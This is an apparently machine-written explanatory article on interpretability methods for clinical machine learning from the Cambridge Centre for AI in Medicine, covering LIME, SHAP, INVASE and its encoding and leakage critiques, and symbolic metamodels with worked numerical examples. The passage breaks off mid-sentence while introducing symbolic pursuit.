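# Interpretability methods for clinicians from the Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine

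## Why clinicians need explanations, and what kinds exist

The Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that develops machine learning for clinical trials, personalised medicine and biomedical discovery. Machine learning here means fitting a predictive model to the records of past patients to estimate outcomes for new ones. The university set up the Centre in 2020, according to *AI can transform health and medicine* by Floto, van der Schaar and McKinney. The drug companies AstraZeneca and GSK agreed to support five new PhD students a year for five years, according to the university's *Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine announces its official launch*.

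Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning, directs the Centre. Her co-director, Andres Floto, is a professor of respiratory biology who treats people with cystic fibrosis. The explanation methods come from van der Schaar's own research group, the van der Schaar Lab. In 2019, before the Centre existed, the group produced INVASE, which picks out the facts that matter for each patient's prediction, and symbolic metamodels, which turn a trained model into an equation. SimplEx, which explains a prediction by comparison with known patients, followed in 2021, after the Centre opened.

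Van der Schaar's team built AutoPrognosis, a decision-support system, first for heart disease and later for cystic fibrosis and breast cancer. It clearly beat the existing methods. In *Interpretability*, a 2020 blog post from the van der Schaar Lab, she writes that this left the team asking why it was better and what anyone could learn from it. She also mentions a clinician who told her he would rather use an older, less accurate model that he trusted than a more accurate one he could not understand.

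One clinician's preference is weak evidence, and the wider evidence is mixed. In the interviews behind *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a 2024 synthesis of qualitative studies, clinicians wanted explanations most when they disagreed with the AI's output. Some did not mind opaque systems, since doctors often cannot explain their own diagnoses either. *To explain or not to explain?*, from 2022, presents the contrary argument that clinicians care more about whether a system performs well in validation than about how it reaches its output. So clinicians do seem to want explanations in some situations, especially when they disagree with the model, which is also when a misleading explanation could do the most damage.

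### A prostate cancer model

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) trained a model that makes a convenient running example. Their data covered 171,942 American men diagnosed with prostate cancer between 2000 and 2016, before it had spread to distant parts of the body. Each record held the man's age, his PSA (a blood protein that tends to rise with prostate cancer), the clinical stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which pathologists assign according to how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. They fitted a neural network to 90% of the records to predict whether a man would die of his cancer, and kept the rest for testing.

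Each of those inputs is a feature. The network is a black-box model because nobody can follow by eye how its layers of learned weights turn the features into a prediction. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar point out in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that writing out every multiplication would not help. They define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a prediction.

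Suppose the network gives a 71-year-old man a high risk of death. A local explanation covers that one prediction; perhaps his secondary Gleason score raised it. A global explanation covers how the network makes predictions for all patients. The two can differ, since age might matter little across the whole cohort but still determine the prediction for a 90-year-old man. Either kind is post hoc if someone produces it after training without changing the network. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short equation or a small decision tree, which a doctor can read directly. Any post hoc explanation can differ from what the network computes, and its fidelity is how closely the two match.

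The two methods that dominate everyday practice both score the importance of features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the 71-year-old's record and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the real record most heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. If the network's output is highly nonlinear even among men very like him, there may be no linear model that represents it faithfully, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

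*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each contributes. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between this man's prediction and the average one. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations to check, from 32 for five features to over a billion for thirty, so SHAP usually approximates. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the original approximations assume independent features and a linear model. Neither assumption fits the example well, since PSA, stage and Gleason scores tend to rise together, and people usually train a neural network when a linear model is inadequate.

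### Five classes of explanation

Importance scores are only one kind of explanation. Imrie and colleagues sort post hoc methods into five classes, and the prostate model can illustrate all of them.

Feature-based explanations, such as LIME and SHAP, rank the inputs by importance. They try to isolate each feature's effect, which is difficult when features act in combination. Example-based explanations point to other patients whom the model treats as similar to the one being assessed. A clinician who knows those patients can check the comparison, and has reason to doubt the new prediction if they look nothing like the current patient or if the model got their outcomes wrong. It is difficult, however, to find out why the model treats two patients as similar.

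Concept-based explanations test whether a model has learned a concept that a person supplies. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, concept activation regions, the user provides examples with and without the concept, and a classifier tries to separate them using the network's latent representation. This representation is the list of numbers the network computes from an input before it produces an output. An earlier technique, concept activation vectors, requires a flat boundary between the two groups, while concept activation regions also allow curved ones.

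For the prostate network, Crabbé and van der Schaar chose the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely a cancer is to spread. The network had never received the grade as an input, yet the classifiers recovered it with 90% to 100% accuracy, and higher grades went with higher predicted mortality. This result is a little less striking than it sounds because doctors compute the grade from the two Gleason scores, which the network did receive, and because the classifiers in this test used flat boundaries. Imrie and colleagues also caution that concept-based methods do not measure how much a concept contributes to the prediction.

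Model-based explanations replace the black box with a more readable second model, called a metamodel, that is fitted to reproduce its outputs. The metamodel might be a set of if-then rules or an equation. In cystic fibrosis, researchers reduced a model with 115 variables to rules that use three. A metamodel only approximates the original, and making it simpler usually makes it less accurate.

Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the patient's record that would have altered the prediction, such as a lower PSA. Several different changes may alter it, so a feature that one counterfactual leaves unchanged can still matter. A counterfactual also shows only how a change would affect the model's prediction, not how it would affect the patient. Some changes are also impossible to act on. A man might learn that a lower Gleason score would have put him in the low-risk group, but he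 cannot change that score or his age.

Imrie and colleagues then match the classes to the people who ask for explanations.

| Who asks | What they ask | Classes that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Which features does the model use? Does it respect known medical concepts? Which earlier patients resemble this one? What would a changed characteristic do to the prediction? | Feature, concept, example, counterfactual |
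| Patients | Which of my characteristics led to this? Who else is like me? What could I change? | Feature, example, counterfactual |
| Regulators | Which features drive predictions? Does the model respect medical concepts? Could an explicit equation replace it? Which patients does it treat as similar? Does a changed feature have the effect that current knowledge suggests? | All five |
| Medical researchers | Which features are predictive, and do they add information? How do they relate to one another? What happens if one changes? | Feature, model, counterfactual |
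| Model developers | Which features should go in, and do they make sense? Does the model use established concepts? | Feature, concept |

Developers perhaps have the most practical use for explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome, so a model could score well in testing by relying on a number with no medical meaning. This fault would be hard to detect from the predictions alone, but a list of the model's most important features would show the ID near the top.

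INVASE is a feature-based method that gives local explanations. Symbolic metamodels are model-based and mainly global. SimplEx is example-based, with a feature-based part that addresses why the model treats two patients as similar. The clinicians' row has no question for a model-based method, which is odd given that the group wants to help clinicians. Elsewhere in the article, however, Imrie and colleagues recommend such methods for building clinicians' trust in a model as a whole. In their scheme, it is mainly researchers and regulators who want equations.

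The classification is not settled even within the lab. The van der Schaar Lab's website lists four types of interpretability: feature importance, similarity classification, transparent equations and concept-based explanations. Another of its pages, *Forging Human-Machine Partnerships*, also lists four types, but has causal explanations instead of concept-based ones. Every list includes the families to which INVASE, metamodels and SimplEx belong. Imrie and colleagues released an open-source library with methods from the different classes and a tool for visualising the results, because health professionals had told them that a lack of easy-to-use software was delaying adoption.

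These methods differ from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as work that examines a neural network's internal computations and intervenes on them to establish what causes what. Feature-importance methods identify which inputs matter but do not explain how the network computes its output from them. An equation fitted to the model's outputs does not explain this either. SimplEx and concept activation regions come closer because they examine latent representations, but they do not alter those representations to see what changes.

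### The "false hope" objection

Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Imrie and colleagues quote, argue that using explanation methods to understand individual predictions offers "false hope". This is partly because of what they call an interpretability gap, which arises from both the choice of method and the way people read its output. They therefore caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

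Imrie and colleagues accept the warning. They grant that explanation methods do not capture exactly how a model works and that different methods applied to one model have led to different conclusions. They also acknowledge the problems with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. This position is much more modest than van der Schaar's 2020 blog post, in which she described her team as "very close to solving the problem of interpretability". In response to the objection, they say that other researchers share their optimism, that saliency maps have advanced medical knowledge, and that Ghassemi and colleagues themselves call explanations "extremely useful when applied to global AI processes".

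Most of this does not address the objection, which concerns explanations of a single patient's prediction. Both sides agree that global explanations are useful. Researchers have learned from saliency maps, but that does not show whether a map helps a doctor reading a single scan. Imrie and colleagues cannot rely on global explanations alone, because they hold that clinicians also need the rationale for the individual patient's prediction. The only relevant result they cite is a tuberculosis study in which 10 of 13 physicians read chest X-rays more accurately with an AI system that gave explanations than without it. As they describe it, that comparison does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

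They agree that explainability should not be required for deployment, yet they open the article by calling it necessary to understand and debug a model before deployment.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, repeats the worry that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and warns that a persuasive explanation may raise a clinician's trust without making errors easier to spot. Among the Cambridge methods, the objection applies fully to INVASE and SimplEx, which explain single predictions. An equation for a whole model is a kind of explanation that Ghassemi and colleagues accept. Answering the objection for INVASE and SimplEx would require evidence that clinicians who see the explanation catch more of the model's mistakes than clinicians who see only the prediction.

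### What the UK regulator's workshop heard

On 18 March 2025 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a virtual workshop on explainability as part of the AI Airlock, a programme that uses real products to work through the regulatory problems of AI medical devices. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, published in October 2025, is an overview of the discussion and not a formal policy position.

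The participants came from the health service, regulators, industry and universities, and agreed that different people need different explanations. Clinicians need to see that a suggestion fits known medical practice before they decide whether to trust it. Regulators need proof of safety and enough detail to check a device against their standards. Developers need to find and fix faults, and may not fully understand a black box they built themselves. The MHRA seldom says which profession a remark came from, so these points are better read as a mixed group's view of each role than as testimony from clinicians. At earlier MHRA workshops, however, clinicians themselves had raised the risk of liability and litigation.

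Participants thought global explanations were more useful to regulators and local ones more relevant to clinicians, a sharper distinction than Imrie and colleagues draw. Participants also worried that too much detail can overload users and lower their confidence, while too little can lead to blind trust. They favoured screens that show a summary first and let users open the details.

Official guidance leans towards feature-based explanations. A British standard on machine learning in medical devices calls for explanations to include feature weightings where possible, which is roughly what SHAP supplies. But participants doubted that statistically derived factors would match clinical reasoning, and they noted that SHAP and LIME rely on models that also need explaining. They suggested, among other things, running several methods and checking whether the results agree. Agreement between SHAP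 and LIME would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the general-purpose version of SHAP is built on LIME's linear approximation.

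## INVASE: choosing the features that matter for each patient

LIME and SHAP score every feature, so a clinician who asks about one patient can get a list as long as the record. INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) instead selects a subset of the features for each patient, a task called instance-wise feature selection.

*End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine* (Yoon, 2020), a doctoral dissertation supervised by van der Schaar, defines INVASE's goal as finding, for each patient, the smallest set of features that gives the same outcome distribution as all the features together. Suppose a man's predicted risk of dying from prostate cancer is 80% based on his two Gleason scores alone, and stays at 80% when his age, PSA and tumour stage are added. The two scores are then the explanation for his prediction. The explanation can differ between patients, so for another man it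 might be his age.

If a man's high PSA and low Gleason score offset each other so that his risk equals the cohort average, the smallest sufficient set under this definition is empty. A doctor would probably still want to know about both.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, the predecessor of INVASE. L2X trains one network to pick the features that carry the most information about a model's output. The user fixes the number of features in advance, and it is the same for every patient. If the number is four, L2X selects an irrelevant feature for a patient with three relevant ones and misses a relevant feature for a patient with five. INVASE instead penalises each feature it selects, so the number can vary between patients.

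### Three networks and a price per feature

The selector network takes the whole record as input and gives each feature a probability of selection. The program then includes or excludes each feature at random according to its probability. The predictor network receives the selected values and a list of which features were selected, and estimates the probability of each outcome. The baseline network estimates the same probabilities from the whole record.

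The selector's loss, which training tries to minimise, has two terms:

KL(outcome given all features ‖ outcome given selected features) + λ × number of features selected

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The developer sets λ, the penalty per feature.

The true probabilities are unknown, so INVASE uses its own networks' estimates instead. For a patient with a recorded outcome, the first term becomes ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the baseline's estimated probability of that outcome and *p* is the predictor's.

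The 71-year-old man from the prostate example died of his cancer. The baseline, which uses all five features, had given that outcome a probability of 0.80. The numbers here are invented, and λ is set to 0.05.

| Features selected | Predictor's probability | ln(*b*/*p*) | Price of features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Two | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| All five | 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

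INVASE selects two features because that gives the lowest total loss. A third would add a penalty of 0.05 and could reduce the rest of the loss by only about 0.01, unless it took the predictor above 0.80.

This calculation is for one man, but the selector trains on thousands. If 0.80 is right, one in five men with the same record does not die of the cancer, and for those men the one-feature prediction scores better than the baseline's. Averaged over both outcomes, the loss is about 0.08 with one feature and 0.10 with two, so a well-trained selector would choose one. With λ at 0.02, it would choose two. The length of an explanation therefore depends on the developer's choice of λ as well as on the patient.

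Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Backpropagation does not work directly for feature selection, because each feature is either selected or not. L2X replaces the random selection with a smooth approximation, which is why it must select a fixed number of features. Trying every subset of features is also impractical, because a record with 31 features has more than two billion subsets.

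INVASE uses actor-critic training, a technique from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its choices. The selector is the actor and samples a set of features. The predictor is the critic, and its loss on those features is the feedback. Training makes selections with a lower loss more probable. Some patients' outcomes are hard to predict whatever the selector picks, so subtracting the baseline's loss makes the feedback less noisy.

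### Tests on synthetic and patient data

Real records do not come with a list of the features that matter, so Yoon began with synthetic data. Each record held 11 random numbers, and a known formula turned some of them into the probability of a positive outcome. Yoon used 10,000 records for training and 10,000 for testing. In three of the datasets, the same features mattered in every record. In the other three, one formula applied when the eleventh feature was below zero and a different one applied otherwise.

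On the datasets with a switch, INVASE found between 85% and 99.8% of the relevant features, and between 1% and 10% of its selections were irrelevant. L2X found 75% to 83% of the relevant features, and 17% to 26% of its selections were irrelevant. On one of the simpler datasets, INVASE found 92% of the relevant features, while LIME found 98% and a tree-based method found all of them. Yoon's claim that INVASE also outperformed every other method on the simpler datasets is therefore not quite right.

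Adding 89 noise features made the task much harder. On the first dataset with a switch, the share of relevant features that INVASE found fell to 66%, and about 40% of the features it selected were now irrelevant. L2X did worse, finding 49% of the relevant features, and 46% of its selections were irrelevant.

Yoon then used two sets of patient records. The first had 31 features for each of 40,409 people with heart failure, and the outcome was death from any cause. The second had 106 features for each of 38,001 participants in cancer screening trials, and the outcome was death from prostate cancer. Yoon measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

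| Outcome | All features | INVASE's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, 3 years | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Heart failure, 5 years | 0.730 | 0.740 |
| Prostate cancer, 5 years | 0.629 | 0.637 |
| Prostate cancer, 10 years | 0.657 | 0.673 |

These gains are small, and the first is well within the margin of error. Still, INVASE discarded features without lowering its score. The seven other selection methods scored between 0.609 and 0.692 when predicting three-year heart failure deaths, all below the model that used every feature.

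INVASE selected about 42% of the heart failure features on average, or roughly 13 per patient. It selected 53% for people with diabetes and 39% for those without. Thirteen features is a lot to take in at the bedside. The patient experiments also measured only predictive accuracy, so they cannot show whether INVASE picked the features a cardiologist would recognise as the reasons for a patient's risk.

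### The encoding problem

In one of the synthetic datasets, Yoon noticed that INVASE almost never selected the switch when its value was below zero, even though the switch determined which formula applied. Yoon's explanation was that the selector had already used the switch to choose the features for the right formula, so the predictor could apply that formula without seeing the switch.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show that this is a general fault of methods that train the selector and predictor together, including INVASE and L2X. Their medical example is troponin, a blood test for heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, heart imaging is the best guide to their risk of death. If troponin is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector could learn to show the imaging result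 or the X-ray and leave out troponin, the test that determined which of them mattered.

The selector can also encode its prediction in its choice of features, which is called the encoding problem. For example, it could select age for every man it predicts will die and PSA for every man it predicts will live. The predictor then learns to predict death whenever it receives an age, whatever the age is. Its predictions are accurate and each explanation is one feature long, but the explanations don't show which features matter for each patient. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the features fully determine the outcome, and there are at least as many features as possible outcomes, the best solution for such a method selects at most one feature. In practice, L2X classified images of handwritten digits with 96% accuracy while selecting a single pixel from each.

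To detect encoding, they built EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the features. Because it isn't trained on the selector's choices, it cannot learn to decode them. REAL-X, their replacement for INVASE, uses the same kind of predictor to train the selector. They compared the methods on three synthetic datasets with a switch, much like Yoon's, and on images.

| Test | INVASE | REAL-X |
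|---|---|---|
| How often it selected the switch | 41%, 47%, 38% | 100% on all three |
| Share of relevant features found | 81%, 80%, 86% | 98%, 97%, 94% |
| Share of selections that were irrelevant | 1.3%, 3.1%, 1.1% | 10.7%, 6.3%, 2.6% |
| Digit accuracy with its own predictor | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Digit accuracy under EVAL-X | 50.3% | 86.7% |
| Average rank from radiologists (1 is best) | 2.85 | 1.08 |

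For the last row, two radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays and ranked four methods by whether the highlighted regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57. INVASE's selections gave 52.3% accuracy on this task under EVAL-X. Guessing would score about 50%, since about half the images showed the condition.

The synthetic result is the most damaging, because the right answer is known and INVASE missed it more than half the time. Jethani and colleagues add that a perfectly trained INVASE would never select the switch, so it did so in 38% to 47% of cases only because its training was incomplete. They also tested a control that copied REAL-X's training procedure but trained the selector and predictor together. It selected the switch in only 25% to 35% of cases, which suggests that joint training is the cause.

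The digit result is harder to interpret. INVASE tended to select much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor training on large inputs. If the selection hardly varies, it can encode little about the digit. Part of the fall to 50.3% may come from EVAL-X, which trains on random halves of the image, about 392 of the 784 pixels, so a much smaller selection is unlike its training inputs. REAL-X has an advantage here because its selector trained against a predictor built the same way as EVAL-X.

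Jethani and colleagues tested their own method, REAL-X, against its rivals. INVASE did better than REAL-X in one respect, selecting fewer irrelevant features on all three synthetic datasets. Some of that advantage may come from the settings, because they tuned each method for accuracy, which left INVASE with a penalty for each selected feature two to four times as high as REAL-X's.

### Fixes and further tests

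Later work has criticized both sides. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) showed that for a selection to reveal nothing beyond the values it shows, the probability of making it must not depend on the outcome or on any feature left out. INVASE's selector reads the whole record before choosing, so nothing in its design enforces this condition.

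They tested this on a problem with ten yes-or-no features, small enough to calculate the best accuracy any selector could reach without leaking information. INVASE and REAL-X both exceeded that limit, which is possible only by leaking.

Their own method, SUWR, picks features in steps and bases each choice only on the values it has already uncovered, so it provably cannot leak. But it must make its first choice before seeing any values, so that choice follows the same rule for every patient. They also reran Yoon's synthetic benchmark. On the first dataset with a switch, INVASE selected the switch 56% of the time, while REAL-X and SUWR always did. But only 10% of INVASE's selections were irrelevant, against 20% for SUWR and 42% for REAL-X. Two groups promoting rival methods have thus found the same weakness and the same strength in INVASE, though Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage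 helps to keep its selections short.

Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues (2024), from Cambridge's departments of computer science and oncology, work on datasets with many features and few patients. Their method, *ProtoGate*, replaces the trained predictor with a vote among the most similar known patients. This vote has no weights to train, so it cannot adapt to how the selector chooses features. However, the selector still takes every feature as input before choosing, so ProtoGate lacks SUWR's guarantee.

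EVAL-X can fail to detect encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews that deliberately encoded the model's prediction in ten words or word fragments. They scored 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to escape detection. *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind REAL-X, proves that EVAL-X does not reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it, and proposes a new score, STRIPE-X. A good EVAL-X score is therefore weak evidence that REAL-X is free of encoding, but INVASE's failure to select the switch does not depend on EVAL-X.

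Van der Schaar still presents INVASE in its original form in *New frontiers in machine learning interpretability*, a set of slides that cites work from 2022. She describes it as discovering the number of relevant features for each patient and does not mention encoding.

### Does it explain the model or the data?

In those slides, a black-box model estimates a patient's risk of dying from Covid-19 at 0.78, and INVASE identifies the features behind the prediction. Here INVASE explains an existing model post hoc. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) instead interpret INVASE as explaining its own predictor, because that predictor learns from patients' actual outcomes, whereas L2X's predictor learns to match the outputs of the model under study.

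The baseline network does not change this goal, because its loss is the same whatever the selector picks. Subtracting that loss makes training more stable. In the worked example, two features that gave the man's death a probability of 0.90 would score better than two that gave 0.79, even though 0.79 is closer to the full model's 0.80.

Other researchers describe INVASE's goal in conflicting ways. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) describes it as finding the features that give predictions closest to those from all the features. *Uncertainty-aware INVASE* (2021), which adapts the method for breast cancer diagnosis, describes it as finding the features that outperform the full set by as much as possible. INVASE's loss fits the second description better. The two goals differ only when the full model's probabilities are wrong,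 which is when a clinician most needs the explanation.

According to Yoon, INVASE can learn from the outcomes in a dataset, in which case it finds features that predict the outcome, or from the outputs of a trained model, in which case it explains that model. To explain a black box, a hospital could give INVASE the black box's predictions instead of the patients' outcomes. Yoon's patient experiments used the real outcomes, however, so they do not test INVASE as an explanation of a separate black box.

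The difference would matter if the prostate network had wrongly learned to ignore PSA. INVASE, trained on real deaths, might still select PSA for the 71-year-old man, because PSA helps predict death. His doctor would then conclude that the network had used his PSA when it had not.

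## Symbolic metamodels: turning a trained model into an equation

A symbolic metamodel avoids that mistake because a program fits it to the network's outputs rather than the patients' outcomes. If the network ignores PSA, changing the PSA value doesn't change its output, so a well-fitted equation leaves PSA out. Alaa and van der Schaar introduced the method in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (2019).

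### Fitting the equation

The program must be able to run the trained model but does not use its internal workings. It rescales each feature to a range of 0 to 1, samples random points across the whole range, and records the model's prediction at each. It then adjusts an equation to minimize the average squared difference between the equation's outputs and those predictions.

To narrow down the possible equations, Alaa and van der Schaar start from a theorem by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition. The full construction puts functions inside other functions, so in practice they use a simpler form:

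g = a function of each feature + a function of each product of two features

With five features, that makes 15 terms. The simpler form loses the theorem's guarantee and cannot reproduce the paper's example, an invented equation for heart disease risk, x₁x₂(1 − x₂e^(−x₁)), where x₁ is age and x₂ is blood pressure. The equation equals zero whenever either feature is zero, so in the simpler form neither feature could have a separate effect, and risk would depend only on the product x₁x₂. But the points (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have the same product and give risks of 0.41 and 0.20.

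### Why Meijer G-functions

The program still has to find the shape of each term. Ordinary symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits the data, often uses genetic programming, which builds many candidate formulas from a fixed set of functions, recombines them and keeps those that fit best. Gradient descent, which improves a model through many small adjustments, cannot search among these functions because no small adjustment turns x² into sin x.

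Alaa and van der Schaar get round this with Meijer G-functions. A G-function is one general formula that becomes an exponential, a logarithm, a polynomial or something more exotic depending on the numbers in it. The formula is an integral made of gamma functions, which extend the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Four whole numbers (m, n, p and q) determine how many gamma functions appear and where, and two lists of parameters, a and b, shift them. Two settings give familiar results:

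| m, n, p, q | Parameters | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | b = 0 | e^(−x) |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | a = 1, 1 and b = 1, 0 | ln(1 + x) |

For the first setting, the integral can be worked out by hand for any value of b:

(1/2πi) ∫ Γ(b − s) xˢ ds = xᵇ(1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + …) = xᵇe^(−x)

Setting b = 0 gives e^(−x), b = 1 gives xe^(−x), and b = 0.5 gives a curve in between. Because b can change smoothly, the program can use gradient descent, which calculates whether a slightly larger b would improve the fit and adjusts b accordingly.

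Gradient descent cannot change the four whole numbers, so the developer fixes them in advance, and every term in the equation shares them. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbé, Zame and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, points out that e^(−x) and ln(1 + x) need different settings, so the method cannot find both at once.

Training may also stop at parameters that match no familiar function. The program therefore checks whether each term belongs to the class of formulas the developer allows, such as polynomials or closed-form expressions (finite combinations of standard functions). If a term fails, the program tries nearby parameter values at random. If none works, it substitutes a polynomial that approximates the term.

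### Reading a risk equation

Suppose the method produced this equation for a model of breast cancer risk:

g = 0.02x₁ + 0.5 ln(1 + x₂) + 0.01x₁x₂

Here x₁ is a woman's age in years above 60, x₂ is the number of her lymph nodes that contain cancer, and g is a risk score. The equation is invented and uses ordinary units instead of the 0-to-1 scale. Differentiating it gives the sensitivity of the score to each feature:

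- to age: 0.02 + 0.01x₂
- to nodes: 0.5/(1 + x₂) + 0.01x₁

| Patient | Sensitivity to age | Sensitivity to nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, four affected nodes (x₁ = 10, x₂ = 4) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Aged 70, no affected nodes (x₁ = 10, x₂ = 0) | 0.02 | 0.60 |

These are local explanations. Age matters three times as much for the first woman as for the second. An additional node matters a third as much for her, because the logarithm flattens as nodes accumulate. The sensitivities are slopes, so they are exact only for very small changes. For example, going from no affected nodes to one adds 0.45 to the score, not the 0.60 the slope would give.

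Differentiating by age and then by nodes gives their interaction, 0.01. Each affected node raises the effect of a year of age by 0.01 for every patient. LIME's linear model would give the two slopes for one woman but not the interaction. Alaa and van der Schaar describe LIME as a special case of their approach for this reason. Ranking the features requires a common scale, since 0.06 per year and 0.20 per node are in different units.

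### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Alaa and van der Schaar gave the method four known functions of one variable and compared it with gplearn, a symbolic regression program. The scores below are R², which is 1 for a perfect match and negative for a formula that does worse than always guessing the average.

| True function | Metamodel, closed form | Metamodel, polynomial | Symbolic regression |
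|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−3x) | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.970 |
| x/(x + 1)² | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.981 |
| sin x | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| A Bessel function | 0.999 | −4.75 | 0.116 |

Bessel functions are wave-like curves common in physics. The closed-form version did best overall, though gplearn's four answers contain only arithmetic, and a wider choice of functions might have helped it. The formula printed for the sine is 1.4x^1.12, which equals 1.4 at x = 1, where the sine is 0.84. A formula that far off cannot have an R² of 0.999, so either the formula or the R² is probably a misprint.

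The second experiment tested feature importance on three synthetic datasets, each with ten features and 1,000 records. Alaa and van der Schaar trained a neural network on each dataset, fitted a metamodel to it and ranked the features by the metamodel's slopes. They compared the rankings with those from SHAP, LIME, L2X, symbolic regression and DeepLIFT, another method that scores features. The metamodel was competitive with L2X, which was designed only for this task, but did not beat the simpler methods in every case.

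Alaa and van der Schaar tested the method on data from 2,000 breast cancer patients in the UK cancer registry. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether a patient would die within five years, based on age, affected nodes, tumour size, tumour grade and oestrogen-receptor status. It reached an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.762 for PREDICT, the most common risk calculator in practice. They then fitted metamodels to both and concluded that PREDICT gives some features too much weight and others too little.

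They write that the equation lets clinicians use XGBoost's accurate model transparently, but the 0.833 is XGBoost's score, and they report no such score for the equation. XGBoost is also an awkward choice because its decision trees make predictions that jump at thresholds, while the equation is smooth. Crabbé and colleagues later warned that their own smooth equations may not suit tree-based models.

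*Discovering Data-Driven Actionable Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support*, Ahmed Alaa's doctoral dissertation (Ibrahim, 2019), describes a much larger application, a breast cancer model called Adjutorium that was trained on 316,690 English patients. Adjutorium combines four machine-learning models, and the metamodel method turned the combination into a risk equation that a doctor could follow. One part of the equation is the same for everyone and covers the curved effects of age and affected nodes. The other is a weighted sum of the patient's features, with different weights for each combination of tumour grade and receptor status. On 571,635 American patients, Adjutorium predicted death from any cause within ten years with an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.756 for PREDICT. The 0.790 is for the four-model combination, so again it does not show how well the equation predicts.

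*Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models* (2021) applied the same method to early data on COVID-19 patients.

### Do cancer guidelines require an equation?

Alaa and van der Schaar give a practical reason for wanting equations, which is that the American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC), the publisher of the staging system for tumours, requires risk models to be transparent equations. This overstates the rule. The committee's checklist, *American Joint Committee on Cancer acceptance criteria for inclusion of risk models* (2016), has 13 conditions for endorsement and 3 grounds for exclusion. In the lecture *The AJCC Gets Personal* (2016), Compton, one of the checklist's authors, gives the relevant condition as "Sufficient detail must be available to implement the model". A neural network with published code and weights might meet it.

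The other conditions include requirements for validation and follow-up, and few models meet them all. The committee had endorsed 2 of 27 breast cancer tools and 2 of 16 prostate cancer tools by the time of Compton's lecture. According to *Incorporating Prognostic Biomarkers into Risk Assessment Models and TNM Staging*, the only prostate models the committee approved are for cancer that has spread and no longer responds to hormone treatment. It accepted none for localised cancer, partly because of doubts about whether the models would generalise, which expressing a model as an equation would not remove.

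Still, a published equation lets others calculate a new patient's risk. *External validation of 87 clinical prediction models supporting clinical decisions* reports that researchers set out to test 922 published breast cancer models on Dutch patients, but 262 lacked the detail needed for this calculation. Some were missing their coefficients. Russo, Mariani and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of Prognostic Models for Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, conclude that researchers must publish the complete equation so that others can test and update it.

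### A shorter equation that is still hard to read

A metamodel can fit the black box well on average but poorly for a particular patient. Sampling points uniformly makes this worse, because a man with a very high PSA and the lowest possible Gleason scores then influences the fit as much as a typical patient does. The equation may therefore be more accurate for rare combinations of values than for the patients clinicians usually see.

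One NeurIPS reviewer of *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (2019) could not see how combinations of Bessel functions would help most practitioners, and wanted a systematic way to trade simplicity against accuracy. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors replied but kept some of these reservations. The NeurIPS summary of the discussion lists the limited evaluation and the claim to be "interpretable" as the main shortcomings. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, is more favourable and calls metamodels a compelling alternative to importance scores, especially when the user wants a short formula.

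The formula is often not short. Ten features produce 55 terms, which Crabbé and colleagues say makes the method hard to use in most practical situations. Their replacement, symbolic pursuit, builds the equation one term at a time. Each term is a G-function of a weighted sum of all the features:

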